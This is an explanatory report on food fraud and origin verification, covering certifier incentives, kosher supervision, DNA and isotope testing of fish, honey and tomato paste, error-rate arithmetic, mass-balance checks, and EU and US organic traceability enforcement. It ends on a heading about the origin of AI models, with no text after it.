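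The worst offender was Beijing Haihang Shidai Certification Centre. It skipped required site visits and forged files to hide this. It also certified outside its approved field, shortened audits and left certificates in force without following up. The regulator withdrew its approval, confiscated 4,180,900 yuan of illegal income and fined it 311,000 yuan. The fine was only about 7% of that income, so losing its approval was probably the more serious penalty.

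A Shenzhen body also lost its approval. Its lead auditor had left an inspection before seeing key sites, and staff invented meeting records to hide this. During the investigation the firm altered its data in the regulator's system and dragged out the case with hearings and lawsuits.

In other cases the auditors found the problem and excused it. Oulisi, a certifier, audited a wire and cable company in Jiangxi province that couldn't produce independent test reports for its products, and accepted a letter promising to fix this. The auditors also recorded the company's missing environmental paperwork as a suggestion for improvement. In Shanghai, a certifier kept power-bank certificates in force although the factories no longer met the conditions.

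Oulisi earned 2,100 yuan from this work, about $300. Another certifier in the list, which cut its audit days because it said its team was experienced, earned 5,000 yuan. No one can do much checking for $300. The Gujarat audits had sold below cost for the same reason. When the buyer of an audit wants only the certificate, auditors compete on price and cut the checking, which is the expensive part. The auditors' lack of time in these cases is therefore partly a result of who pays them.

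Certifiers also sometimes lacked the power to investigate or act. After the television programme criticised conditions on farms that supply Parma ham, CSQA replied that animal welfare was the state veterinary service's responsibility and that it had no right to contest welfare conditions. A certifier whose remit is limited to the control plan may see a serious problem and have no place on its form to record it. In the horsemeat chain, no single certifier could have inspected the books of a trader in another country.

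Sometimes, though, an auditor didn't need more time or power to find obvious problems. In a case about food safety rather than origin, a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and pools of stagnant water at two of its plants (Lytton, 2014, *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*).

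### The case for letting producers pay

Defenders of paid certification point out that governments seldom pay for enough inspectors. By the late 1930s New York City and New York State had 16 kosher inspectors between them for the city's 18,000 kosher food businesses. Fees can pay for many more inspectors. Defenders also argue that certifiers have a reputation to protect, because producers gain nothing from buying a mark that shoppers distrust. A certifier that expects years of business from hundreds of clients shouldn't risk that business to please one of them. Accreditation strengthens this incentive, since a certifier that loses it can lose every client at once.

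Suppose a certifier that depends on repeat business has 100 equally valuable clients, and one will leave unless it passes. Passing that client saves 1% of the business but risks all of it. Leniency is therefore profitable only if the chance of being exposed and shut down is below 1%. With five clients, the threshold is 20%. This is a reason to prefer large certifiers, and Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation works better in concentrated markets. They add that in the United States even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight.

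The calculation also assumes that exposure would ruin the certifier. If exposure costs the certifier with 100 clients only a tenth of its business, leniency is profitable whenever the risk of exposure is below 10%. IPQ was suspended for three months, more than two years after the ham fraud emerged, and the consortium still expected IPQ to carry on until its successor was ready. A certifier in that position has little reason to fear its accreditor.

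Reputation has a similar weakness. Certifiers have one reputation among shoppers and another among producers, but only producers choose the certifier. A reputation for strictness attracts clients if shoppers know the certifier's name and care about it. Otherwise, producers with something to hide will look for a lenient certifier. Both effects appeared to some degree in Gujarat. A separate paper by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but the market as a whole still produced false reports.

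### Kosher supervision

Kosher food is the usual example of paid certification that works. *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton, 2023) uses it as the basis for a general model of how to verify qualities that buyers can't see. Kosher status depends mostly on process, such as how an animal was slaughtered or what else went through the machinery. Fraud in kosher food was once notorious. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher wasn't. Industry and consumer groups put the figure between 50% and 65%.

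The change came with packaged food and professional agencies, led by the Orthodox Union (OU). Earlier, a company typically paid a local rabbi directly, and the rabbi needed the money. From 1950 Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg built the OU into an organisation that charged companies centrally and paid its rabbis fixed salaries. Companies still pay the OU, but its inspectors don't lose income by refusing to certify a product. This is close to the flat fee in Gujarat, though the OU's clients still choose their agency.

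Lytton gives several reasons why kosher agencies stay honest. Companies want the mark because it sells food, and the agencies compete on their reputation for reliability. They also depend on one another. An agency that certifies ice cream has to trust whoever certified the vanilla extract, and it watches that agency closely because a non-kosher ingredient would make the ice cream non-kosher. Five agencies control more than 80% of the US market, which makes common standards easier to enforce. A core of observant consumers reads labels, phones hotlines and passes on warnings. The staff believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a grievous sin.

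The reported error rates are low, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The OU certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 suspect uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50 cases, or one product in 10,000. That counts only the mistakes somebody noticed. A customer can spot a dairy ingredient listed on a package marked dairy-free, but can't tell that a tank held animal fat the week before. New York State's figures are better evidence, because trained state inspectors visited the factories. Between 2005 and 2010 they made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 plants and found four violations, along with 16 warnings. In 2011 the state dismissed ten inspectors because of budget cuts, leaving the head of the division with no staff.

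So industrial kosher certification is probably reliable, but it is less clear whether the agencies' virtues are the reason, because the incentive to cheat also shrank. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision until it is sold, so a butcher who skipped both saved money on every pound. A cake-mix factory pays for an occasional inspection and spreads the cost over tens of thousands of boxes, so the extra profit from cheating, the *G* of the deterrence formula, is close to zero. Lytton himself says that lower unit costs greatly reduced the incentive for fraud. Organic grain is more like the butcher's meat of 1925, because the premium is large and a seller who cheats can collect it on every bushel.

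Organic certification also lacks some of the features that Lytton credits. Shoppers see the same government seal whichever certifier approved the food, so certifiers have less reputation to lose with the public. Few shoppers watch organic labels as closely as observant Jews watch kosher ones, and an ingredient list wouldn't show where the grain grew. Certifiers also police each other less. A kosher agency can refuse an ingredient if it distrusts the rabbi who approved it, but US organic rules require accredited certifiers to accept one another's decisions, so the certifier of a chicken farm that bought Constant's grain had to accept his certificate.

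## What can tests of the food itself prove?

A laboratory can test a fish fillet without trusting the seller, the certifier or the paperwork, which gives it a large advantage over an auditor who relies on invoices. But every test compares the food with a reference, and many disputes over results are about that comparison.

### What a laboratory compares

Laboratories usually identify a fish's species by DNA barcoding. They read a short stretch of a gene that differs between species but varies little within one, and compare it with a library of sequences from fish that specialists have identified. The method also works on many cooked products, because DNA often survives processing that destroys proteins (FoodNavigator, *Fish fraud threatens industry profits and consumer safety*, 2026). A barcode can't distinguish a farmed salmon from a wild one of the same species, so chemists measure their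 fatty acids, which differ between wild and farmed fish.

Tests for region rely on what the food absorbed as it grew. Many elements have lighter and heavier forms, called stable isotopes, whose proportions vary with local water, climate and soil. Plants also take up trace elements, such as strontium, from local water and rocks. To infer a region from these measurements, a laboratory needs authentic samples from the claimed region and the likely alternatives. It then judges which group the unknown sample resembles most. If the food came from a region that nobody sampled, the best match will be wrong.

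Tests for genetic modification and pesticide residues can provide evidence of how a crop was grown. A GMO test for soybeans measures the amount of an inserted DNA sequence relative to a gene every soybean carries, and gives the result as a percentage. It can't distinguish organic beans from sprayed beans of an unmodified variety, so it didn't detect the fraud in Randy Constant's later grain. A residue test checks for a fixed list of chemicals, so it misses any that are not on the list or that broke down before harvest.

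### How many fish labels are wrong?

*Food fraud in the fisheries and aquaculture sector* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the most recent global figure, that "up to 20 percent" of fishery and aquaculture products are mislabelled. A later FAO web page has "at least 20 percent", which makes the figure a minimum instead of a maximum. When it announced the report, FAO (2026) acknowledged that there is no official estimate and that no solid baseline studies exist.

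The FAO report also puts the probability of fraud in the sector at 20.6%, against 13.4% for meat. Both numbers come from *A holistic approach to food safety risks* (Marvin et al., 2016), which describes a statistical model built from 1,393 fraud cases in European and American databases. Such a model can show which foods appear most often in recorded cases, but not the chance that a fillet on sale is fraudulent.

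Surveys of actual fish give very different answers. Among those that FAO cites, 43% of samples in Peru were false, and in China 75.5% of products belonged to species outside the expected family. The newest large American review, from 2025, shows where much of the variation comes from. Ahles, Mireles DeWitt and Hellberg, in *A meta-analysis of seafood species mislabeling in the United States*, pooled 35 studies that had tested 4,179 samples bought between 2010 and 2023. They counted 39.1% as mislabelled, but that figure covers two quite different problems. In 26.2% of samples the fish was another species, while 17.1% carried a name that the Food and Drug Administration doesn't accept, such as "unagi" for eel or plain "crab" for blue crab. (Some samples had both faults.)

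Even the 26.2% probably overstates how often American shoppers take home the wrong species, because researchers looking for fraud test products such as red snapper from sushi restaurants more often than shoppers buy them. The ten most popular seafoods, led by shrimp, salmon and canned tuna, make up 76% of American consumption but only 43% of the samples. In that group, 13.9% of samples were not the species they were sold as, compared with 42.5% for the species tested most often outside it, such as red snapper and halibut. If the samples had matched consumption, with the same rates inside and outside the top ten, the overall figure would have been about 19%. That may still be too high, since studies of popular species can also target suspicious sellers. One North Carolina study tested only shrimp sold as "local" and found that a third were a species mostly farmed abroad.

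A wrong species does not always mean fraud, either. Four-fifths of the amberjack samples turned out to be another species, mainly because sellers used the name "yellowtail" for buri, a related fish. Ahles and colleagues attribute this to trouble translating a Japanese name.

The same study can also sound alarming or reassuring depending on which number is reported. One announcement from Chapman University, where Ahles and Hellberg work, stressed "relatively low" substitution among America's favourite seafoods. The university's *Does your seafood label look fishy* (2025) said that nearly 40% of labels may be wrong.

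### Certified fish

DNA tests find much less mislabelling among certified fish. In *DNA barcoding validates species labelling of certified seafood*, Barendse, Roel and colleagues (2019) tested products with the blue label of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies fisheries as sustainable. DNA clearly identified the species in 1,402 products and contradicted the label on 13 (0.9%). The team then traced those 13 through supply-chain records and found only two that looked deliberate. Most of the others contained a different certified species, so nobody had an obvious profit from the substitution.

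MSC paid for the study and employed five of its seven authors. They compared their result with an average mislabelling rate of 30% from an earlier review of 51 studies and credited the certification programme with deterring fraud. That comparison is too generous to the programme. In one round of its own testing, MSC found that 5% of a small control group of uncertified fish was mislabelled. Alaska pollock, a cheap fish that few sellers would bother to fake, also made up a fifth of the certified samples. The label probably reduces swaps, but the fair baseline looks closer to 5% than to 30%.

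A species test also can't detect a swap between stocks of the same species, which matters to MSC because it certifies particular fisheries, not whole species. Patagonian toothfish, sold in shops as Chilean sea bass, lives in several parts of the southern ocean, and MSC had certified the stock around South Georgia. The biologist Peter Marko and colleagues tested the fish in American shops and reported in 2011 that some certified toothfish had DNA types unknown in that stock. MSC answered that the method can't assign a single fish to a population. In its own reference samples, 96% of South Georgia fish had one genetic type and 96% of Falkland Islands fish had another, so a few fish from each place looked as if they came from the other. MSC also said it couldn't trace the products because Marko's team hadn't provided details of where and when it bought the fish, despite four requests.

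Marko then tested for mercury, a measurement that didn't depend on the DNA library. Toothfish from Chilean waters contain about three times as much mercury as those from South Georgia. In *Seafood Substitutions Obscure Patterns of Mercury Contamination in Patagonian Toothfish*, Marko, Nance and van den Hurk (2014) reported an average of 0.31 parts per million in 17 certified toothfish with the expected DNA types, and 0.63 in five with unexpected types. One of the five had little mercury and a DNA type known only from Heard Island, another cold-water stock. South Georgia fish would have to average about 160 cm long to reach the mercury levels of the other four, but the typical catch there is 75 cm. Those four therefore probably came from somewhere else, though they are too few to show how common such swaps are.

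### Honey

Honey is harder to test, because a syrup maker can closely match its main sugars, fructose and glucose. One long-established test measures carbon-13, the heavier isotope of carbon. Maize and sugar cane make sugar by a different chemical route from most of the flowers that bees visit, so their sugar contains slightly more carbon-13. Chemists compare the carbon-13 in the honey's sugar with that in its protein, since added syrup brings in sugar but almost no protein. If the two differ clearly, somebody has probably added syrup.

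Syrup from rice, wheat or sugar beet largely defeats this test, because those plants make sugar by the same chemical route as the flowers. Laboratories therefore compare the individual sugars in the honey and look for traces of syrup-making. For example, the enzymes used to turn starch into sugar can leave behind long chains of sugar molecules.

*EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of these tests on 320 consignments of imported honey. Authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland took the samples at random, mostly at the border, in the winter of 2021–22. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested them and judged 147 of the consignments, or 46%, suspicious.

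An earlier EU survey, from 2015–17, had found 14%, but its laboratories used different methods, so the two figures don't show that fraud tripled. The older version of the carbon test, which detects maize and cane syrup, didn't help in 2021–22. Ždiniaková and colleagues concluded that adulterators had switched to other syrups. They had a financial incentive, because imported honey cost €2.32 a kilo on average and rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60.

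The accuracy of the 46% figure depends on how often the tests flag genuine honey. A consignment counted as suspicious if it failed any one of six criteria. The laboratory found two or more markers in only 44% of the suspicious cases, so suspicion of the other 82 or so consignments rests on a single marker. The carbon test has a small risk of false alarms. Its limits come from 451 authentic honeys and should pass 99.7% of genuine samples in each comparison. The laboratory made ten comparisons per consignment, so at most 3% of genuine consignments, about ten in 320, should fail by chance. The real number was probably lower, because the laboratory also widened the limits to allow for its own measurement error.

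Ždiniaková and colleagues give no such error rate for the traces of syrup-making. If some genuine honeys naturally contain one of these substances, the 82 may include honest consignments. The tests also detected markers without measuring how much syrup had been added. The laboratory was not formally accredited for these tests, so a national authority might have to test the honey again before acting against an importer. The researchers describe the honey only as "suspicious" and warn against applying the percentages to other periods.

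The country figures can also mislead. All ten consignments from the United Kingdom failed, but the paperwork suggests much of this honey came from other countries and only passed through Britain.

### Tomato paste

In 2024 the BBC had Source Certain, an Australian firm that checks origins, test 64 tomato purées from Britain, Germany and the United States. The firm compared their trace elements with those of samples from China and Italy. The results suggested that 17 of the purées contained Chinese tomatoes, and the Italian processor Antonio Petti had made ten of those, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *supermarket "Italian" tomato purees likely contain ingredients produced with forced labour*. The BBC also had shipping records showing that Petti received more than 36 million kg of tomato paste between 2020 and 2023 from Xinjiang Guannong, a company in China's Xinjiang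 region, and its subsidiaries.

Giuseppe Caprotti reports that Petti told the BBC it had stopped buying from Xinjiang Guannong after the United States imposed sanctions in 2020, but still bought paste from another Chinese company. Supermarkets disputed the test. One objected that trace elements alone can't show where a tomato grew, according to Grocery Gazette's *UK supermarkets accused of selling ‘Italian’ tomato purée with Chinese origins*. Morrisons said that its audit had traced its purée to an approved supplier in California, and cited its own tests of both isotopes and trace elements. The Rotten Apple, a newsletter on food fraud, quoted Alison Johnson of the testing company Food Forensics, who said that the BBC's laboratory seemed to have used a single reference sample from Xinjiang and that sound conclusions need more robust reference samples.

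Johnson's objection is serious, because one sample can't show how much tomatoes vary within Xinjiang. The shipping records don't depend on a reference sample, but on their own they show only that Petti imported Chinese paste, not which tubes it went into. Neither kind of evidence could show whether anyone had forced the pickers to work, which was the BBC's main concern. A chemical test can at best place the tomatoes in a region where forced labour is likely.

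The same dispute has since arisen in Australia, where the broadcaster ABC had local tomato products tested. Source Certain was more than 98% confident that the tomatoes in the failed products came from China, according to Procurement and Supply's *Forensic tomato testing raises supply chain traceability and forced labour concerns*. Simplot, which owns the Leggo's brand, rejected the findings and said it had documents tracing its products to Australian farms. The test was meant to check such documents, so they can't settle the dispute unless someone independent verifies them.

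### How much a failed test proves

A figure such as 98% sounds decisive, but how much a failed test proves also depends on how common false goods are. Suppose 10% of lots carry a false label, and a test catches 90% of the false lots and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 lots, 100 are false, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest lots. That makes 135 flagged lots, and a third of them are honest. In general, if *b* is the share of false lots, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *e* the share of honest lots that it wrongly flags, then

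honest share of flagged lots = (1 − *b*) × *e* / [(1 − *b*) × *e* + *b* × *c*]

If only 1% of lots are false, about 85% of flagged lots are honest, but if half are false, only about 5% of flagged lots are honest. An inspector who tests suspicious sellers therefore gets more reliable alarms than one who tests at random with the same equipment, but can't use the results to estimate how common fraud is. A 5% error rate is plausible, since MSC's toothfish test would have assigned about 4% of genuine South Georgia fish to the wrong population.

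Passing the test is stronger evidence in this example. Only 10 of the 865 lots that pass are false.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would again flag 81 of the 90 false lots but only two or three of the 45 honest ones, so about 3% of the lots that failed twice would be honest. A second laboratory using the same reference samples might repeat the first one's error, so measuring mercury added more to the toothfish case than repeating the DNA test would have.

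The same reasoning can correct a survey. If a test flags a share *s* of all samples, the true share of false ones is

*b* = (*s* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

For the honey survey, *s* is 46%. With the example's error rates, the true share of adulterated honey would be 48%. If the test wrongly flagged 25% of genuine honey, the true share would be about 32%. If it flagged only 5% of genuine honey but missed half of the adulterated honey, the true share would be 91%. Random sampling makes the survey fair to importers but doesn't make the test more accurate.

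### Counting bushels

Comparing a farm's sales with what its land can grow can reveal fraud without a laboratory test. Suppose a farm has 1,000 certified acres that yield 40 bushels each, or 40,000 bushels in total. If it sells 100,000 bushels as certified, about 60,000 must have come from somewhere else. Even an exceptional yield of 60 bushels an acre would still leave 40,000 bushels that the farm could not have grown.

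This calculation, called a *mass balance*, only limits how much the farm can plausibly sell as organic. If drought cuts the yield to 25 bushels an acre, the farm harvests 25,000 bushels. The farmer can then buy 15,000 ordinary bushels and sell 40,000 as organic without exceeding the limit. An inspector who knew what the neighbours harvested that year could lower the limit and might notice the excess. Even the lower limit would not have exposed Mark Haines's treated seed.

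Someone also has to add up the farm's sales to all its buyers. If the farm sells 20,000 bushels to each of five buyers, it has sold 100,000 bushels from land that could produce 40,000, but each buyer sees only its own 20,000. Constant's customers couldn't have compared his sales with what his land could produce, because the public database didn't list his acres. MSC runs such checks on its supply chains alongside its DNA tests, according to its *From Ocean to Plate*. These checks could in principle catch a swap between two stocks of the same species, which a barcode would miss.

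Kona coffee shows the power and limits of such a count. In 2019, farmers in Kona, a small growing district on the island of Hawaii, sued Costco, Walmart, Amazon and other companies, alleging that the district grew about 2.7 million pounds of green coffee a year while shops sold more than 20 million pounds under the Kona name. The real gap was wider, because beans lose weight when roasted. But Hawaiian law allowed blends with only 10% Kona beans to use the name, and 2.7 million pounds is enough for 27 million pounds of such a blend. The totals showed that most of the coffee came from elsewhere, but not which bags misled the buyer. To test particular products, the farmers used laboratory analysis that compared ratios of elements such as strontium and zinc with those in authentic Kona beans. The companies' settlements totaled about $41 million.

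### What starts a case

There seem to be no figures on how often fraud cases start with tests, quantities or informants. The closest data are the 715 food fraud notifications from 1979 to 2018 that Soon and Abdul Wahab (2022) used to build a statistical model in *A Bayesian Approach to Predict Food Fraud Type and Point of Adulteration*. The records include where in the supply chain the problem was detected, but this doesn't show how it was detected, so "retailer" could mean that a shop ran a DNA test or that an employee reported the fraud.

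Individual cases suggest that what tests can prove depends on the claim. A DNA test exposed the horsemeat, while a competitor's tip probably exposed Constant. In the honey survey, test results pointed investigators to particular firms. OLAF (2023), the EU's anti-fraud office, said that 133 importers and exporters were involved in the suspicious consignments and that investigators had looked into 44 more operators, many of them because of OLAF's own work. These cases include only frauds that somebody caught, so they can't show which method misses the most.

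Tests would start more cases if inspectors ran more of them. FAO says less than 1% of American seafood imports are tested. Suppose inspectors test one lot in 100 at random with a method that catches 90% of false lots. A single false lot then has a 0.9% chance of being caught, and a seller who ships 50 false lots a year has about a 36% chance of failing at least one test. That is much higher than the 5% annual risk in the earlier deterrence example, but a trader who ships one false lot and stops would almost certainly escape detection.

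## How often does the paper trail break, and have reforms helped?

An origin claim is only as reliable as the documents behind it when no test can settle it or nobody runs one. EU law requires every food business to record its immediate suppliers and customers. No firm has to hold the whole trail, so an authority tracing food back to the farm must ask one company after another.

### Following 105 organic products

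For its 2019 report, the European Court of Auditors chose 105 organic products and asked the Commission and the authorities of 18 member states to trace each one back to the farm. They also had to produce an organic certificate for every business in the chain, valid when it handled the goods. The Court had done a similar exercise for a 2012 report.

| Where the businesses were | Complete trail, 2012 report | Complete trail, 2019 report |
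|---|---|---|
| All in one member state | 68% | 83% |
| In several member states | 38% | 71% |
| At least one outside the EU | 62% | 58% |

Tracing across borders inside the EU improved a lot, but tracing of imports didn't improve. The apparent fall for imports, from 62% to 58%, is probably noise. If the three groups were about the same size, each product would account for about three percentage points, so the fall amounts to one or two products.

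A gap in the trail isn't proof of fraud. The Court blamed complicated supply chains, poor coordination between authorities, and certificate databases that are of little use unless you already know which certifier approved the firm. Some products took more than three months to trace, by which time fresh food would have been eaten or thrown away. Longer chains are also more likely to have gaps because each handover is another chance for papers to be missing. If each handover has a 95% chance of being fully documented, a chain of three handovers is complete 86% of the time and a chain of ten only 60%.

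Some of the documents that did exist were wrong. Pita bread carried the label "EU Agriculture" although its wheat came from Moldova, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. In Czechia, customs officers endorsed certificates before anyone had decided whether to test the goods, so some certificates recorded laboratory tests that never took place.

One wrong entry let a consignment of wheat avoid extra tests. After a run of irregularities, the Commission and the member states had agreed to do these tests on organic goods from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Russia. The wheat came from Kazakhstan through Turkey, but the certifier entered Turkey as the country of origin, so the British authorities didn't test it. The Court treats this as an error and doesn't allege fraud, but a fraudster trying to avoid the tests would have made the same entry.

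The Court traced another product to a Turkish company whose single certificate covered 10 growing sites and 15 processing sites in Turkey, Ethiopia, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It asked for the inspection report behind the certificate and received eight pages that omitted the dates of the visits and what the inspectors had checked at each site. Checking only that the certificate was valid would not have revealed these gaps.

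The Commission had withdrawn recognition from seven certifiers outside the EU, but on average four months passed before each decision took effect, and the certifiers kept issuing certificates in the meantime.

### Twenty-four olive oils

The European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026) covers 28 oils, seven bought in each of Belgium, Greece, Spain and Italy, for which auditors asked the national authorities for the records. Of these, 24 were virgin or extra virgin, which must state their origin. For EU oil, the records must lead back to the area where the olives grew and the mill that pressed them. For oil from elsewhere, they need only lead back to the country.

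Sixteen of the 24 came from a single member state, and the authorities traced all of them, four as far as the mill and twelve to the farmers. The other eight were blends from several countries, and tracing failed for four of them. Two of those four were blends from different EU countries, and the other two mixed EU and non-EU oil. In one of the mixed blends, tracing failed for both the EU and non-EU portions, even though the label "EU and non-EU" allows oil from any country.

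The auditors hadn't targeted suspicious bottles, but their sample was small. If one in six single-country oils in the shops had a broken paper trail, a sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

Blends are harder to verify because every source has to be traced. If each source independently has a 90% chance of being traced, a blend of three can be verified 73% of the time. Borders also make tracing harder, because an authority can inspect firms only in its own country. Elsewhere it has to ask a foreign authority, which may keep different records or answer late. The authorities traced none of the oils to the farm once the trail had left their own country.

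Spain and Italy have tried to fix the part of the paper trail they control by requiring every operator to enter each movement of olive oil in a national electronic register, including movements inside its own premises. In Spain, operators must make the entry before the oil leaves, and the system generates the document that travels with it, so a tanker with no entry is already in violation. Italian operators have six days to record a transfer, so a missing entry doesn't prove a violation during that time. The registers also make mass-balance checks easier, and of the four countries only Spain and Italy ran those systematically. Greek inspectors generally looked only one supplier back, and the Belgian authorities didn't check whether the stated origin was true.

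The registers probably don't explain why the single-country oils passed, since some of the 16 were Greek and Greece was still working on its digital system at the time of the audit. The registers mainly add a check on quantities, which depends on what operators enter. Only some regions record the olives as well as the oil. Elsewhere, a mill could overstate how many olives it pressed and pass off cheap foreign oil as the extra output. The registers also don't track oil across borders. The Court wants the Commission to help countries make their systems compatible by 2028.

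### American ports before 2024

The United States began requiring import certificates in 2012 for organic goods from countries whose organic rules it accepts as equivalent. In September 2017, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported in *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements* that the department had no system for checking those certificates when the goods arrived. The office's auditors visited seven ports. Customs officials told the department that they had little capacity for extra work and no authority to review organic papers. Only 40 of more than 21,800 tariff codes were for organic goods, so the government couldn't count most organic imports.

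The auditors also found that a properly certified shipment could lose its organic status at the port. If inspectors found pests, the owner could have the cargo fumigated with chemicals that are used on ordinary produce but forbidden under organic rules. Nothing then stopped the owner from selling it as organic, and the certificate would still look valid because it was issued before the fumigation.

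The same year, investigators found that three shipments of corn and soybeans, each weighing 36 to 46 million pounds, had come from uncertified producers around the Black Sea. By then, about 21 million pounds of one shipment had already been distributed, mostly as feed for organic livestock.

### The rule of March 2024

The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule (USDA, 2023) took full effect on 19 March 2024. The department used the example of an organic egg to explain why the rule was needed. An uncertified trader buys corn from a certified farm, and the corn is stored in an uncertified warehouse. An uncertified broker then sells it to a grain supplier without either side learning who the other is. The supplier mixes it with imported corn and sells it to a feed mill, which supplies the egg farm. At several of these steps, no certifier had the right to inspect the records.

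Most of those traders and brokers now need certification themselves, as do importers. Every organic import shipment needs its own electronic certificate. At each annual inspection, the certifier must do a mass balance and trace goods back to the previous certified business. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5% of their clients without warning.

Since 1 October 2025, importers have also faced harsher consequences when a certificate is missing. Jesse Nichols, in *Imports Arriving in the U.S. Without a Valid NOP Import Certificate*, a notice from the certifier CCOF, explains that importers could previously remove the organic label and sell the goods as ordinary. Now they must ship the goods back, destroy them or, if the importer is certified, give them away. The change could help deter fraud. Suppose a trader buys ordinary soybeans at $500 a tonne, hoping to sell them as organic for $1,000.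 Under the old rule, a trader who was caught could still sell them for $500 and lose almost nothing. Under the new rule, the trader could lose the whole $500 plus freight.

### The newest figures

In her 2026 presentation *National Organic Program (NOP) Update*, Jennifer Tucker, who runs the USDA's organic programme, reported 302,599 electronic certificates between March 2024 and early December 2025. In 2025, certificates and customs filings matched in 95% of cases. That year the USDA and customs kept more than 20 tonnes of goods out of the country and diverted 12,000 tonnes, worth about $7.7 million, to the ordinary market.

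According to the latest figures, from a USDA bulletin reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), officials blocked more than 417 tonnes worth over $8.3 million from January to June 2026 and diverted another 62 tonnes. The shift from diverting goods to blocking them is consistent with the end of relabelling. More than 200 tariff codes now cover organic products, so officials can spot an unusually large shipment or one from a country that doesn't normally export organic goods.

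It's hard to tell from these totals whether fraud has fallen. A rise could mean more cheating or better detection, and a single cargo can greatly change the tonnage. The smallest of the three Black Sea shipments weighed about 16,000 tonnes, more than the 12,000 tonnes diverted in all of 2025.

The best sign that enforcement works predates the rule. In 2018 and 2019 the USDA compared the yields that Black Sea farms claimed with what their land could produce, and followed up reports of suspicious imports. At least 180 operations in the region, 60% of the total, lost their organic certification. The region's share of American organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, but the drop was large, and it came from checking quantities and following up tips.

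### Honest goods or complete paperwork?

A foreign exporter's certifier signs the import certificate, which records the origin, type and quantity of the goods. This improves on a certificate like Randy Constant's, which covered only a farm, because officials can now add up what an exporter has shipped.

The Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *New HTS Code Flagging and Filing Reminders*, a US customs notice about changes in February 2026, warns that some filers enter the ten-digit number of a certified business where the 21-character number of the shipment's certificate belongs. Some of the mismatched 5% is therefore probably clerical error. At about 3,500 certificates a week, that 5% would be roughly 175 a week, and a deliberate falsehood could easily go unnoticed among them.

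A missing certificate is a good lead for investigators. USDA's *Organic Insider* reports that irregularities in the data led the agency in 2025 to two importers of Chinese goods, one of plant extracts and juices and the other of frozen vegetables. Both had imported products without certificates and sold them as organic. The first couldn't show that its goods were organic, and its supplier temporarily lost its certification.

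A certificate that is present is much weaker evidence about the goods, because it depends on a certifier whom the exporter usually chooses and pays. At the port of Long Beach, officials picked out pea protein as a high-risk product. One shipment had no valid certificate, and a laboratory test disqualified another by finding a forbidden substance, according to a later USDA bulletin. Organic raspberries from Mexico failed a residue test in 2025 even though both the trader and the grower were certified. The grower had sprayed non-organic onion fields and hadn't cleaned the equipment properly before using it on organic land. No document would have revealed this carelessness.

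Staff learned more by visiting Uruguay, which supplied the United States with $552 million of organic beef in 2025. The country tracks cattle from birth to slaughter, and the staff confirmed that it had enough organic animals to account for the exports. They also found weaknesses in how certifiers verified and tracked the animals, but no major violations.

None of this gives the share of certified shipments whose certificates are false, because officials sample the shipments they suspect. A random sample, like the EU's honey survey, would give a better estimate.

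Import certificates also don't address domestic fraud, and 65% of the complaints the programme received in its 2025 fiscal year concerned only American operations. The rule relies on inspectors to catch this fraud. If a certifier makes unannounced visits to 5% of its farms each year, on random days, a farmer whose treated seed is visible on five days a year has a 0.07% chance of a surprise visit on one of those days. The annual mass-balance check is more promising. The USDA says that such checks would have exposed Constant earlier, and they probably would have if his certifier had compared all his sales with his acreage. But Tucker lists these checks among certifiers' weak points, along with incomplete entries in the database of certified farms. The programme levied just over $845,000 in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, less than a tenth of what Constant's fraud was probably worth annually.

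### The cost to honest producers

The USDA estimated the rule's cost at about $19 million a year, more than half of it in the United States, and its benefits at about $33 million. These totals don't show how the cost affects farms of different sizes. If the extra records take 40 hours at $25 an hour, they cost $1,000 on a farm of any size. That is 5% of sales for a grower who sells $20,000 of vegetables and 0.05% for one who sells $2 million of grain.

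Farmers have complained about the hours the rule demands, and certifiers have raised their fees to pay for training and longer inspections, according to Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). Even Tucker acknowledged that the rule had led to "ballooning" farm plans, the documents in which producers describe their methods, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Rescheduled Virtual Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report* (2026). Very small farms don't need certification, but uncertified farms can't use the official seal or sell their crops as organic ingredients.

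Tighter certification rules may have pushed out small producers in India. The USDA stopped accepting certifiers approved by the Indian government and gave farms and firms until July 2022 to find one that it had accredited itself. The number of certified operations fell by 63%, from 4,023 to 1,471. The department suggests that the drop may indicate how much non-compliance there had been. But the value of imports fell by only about 40%, so the operations that left were probably smaller than average, and some may have been honest producers who couldn't afford a new certificate.

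Honest farmers also lose when fraud goes unchecked. According to The Packer's *Organic watchdog releases white paper on ‘uninspected’ organic imports*, the campaign group OrganicEye argues that uninspected imports have driven American farmers out of lucrative markets. Another day of paperwork may be worthwhile for a small grain farmer competing with false organic corn, but it benefits a vegetable grower who sells at a farm gate much less.

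The USDA has supported a common template for farm plans, which 11 certifiers were using by spring 2026 (Organic Trade Association, 2026). In January the USDA's advisory board also voted for certifiers to match their scrutiny to the risk each business poses. That would spare most small farms the closest scrutiny, but its effectiveness would depend largely on how certifiers score risk. Constant's record of passed inspections would have made him look safe for more than a decade, even though he would have ranked among the riskiest businesses by grain sold per certified acre.

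## Which claims about the origin of AI models have already proved wrong?

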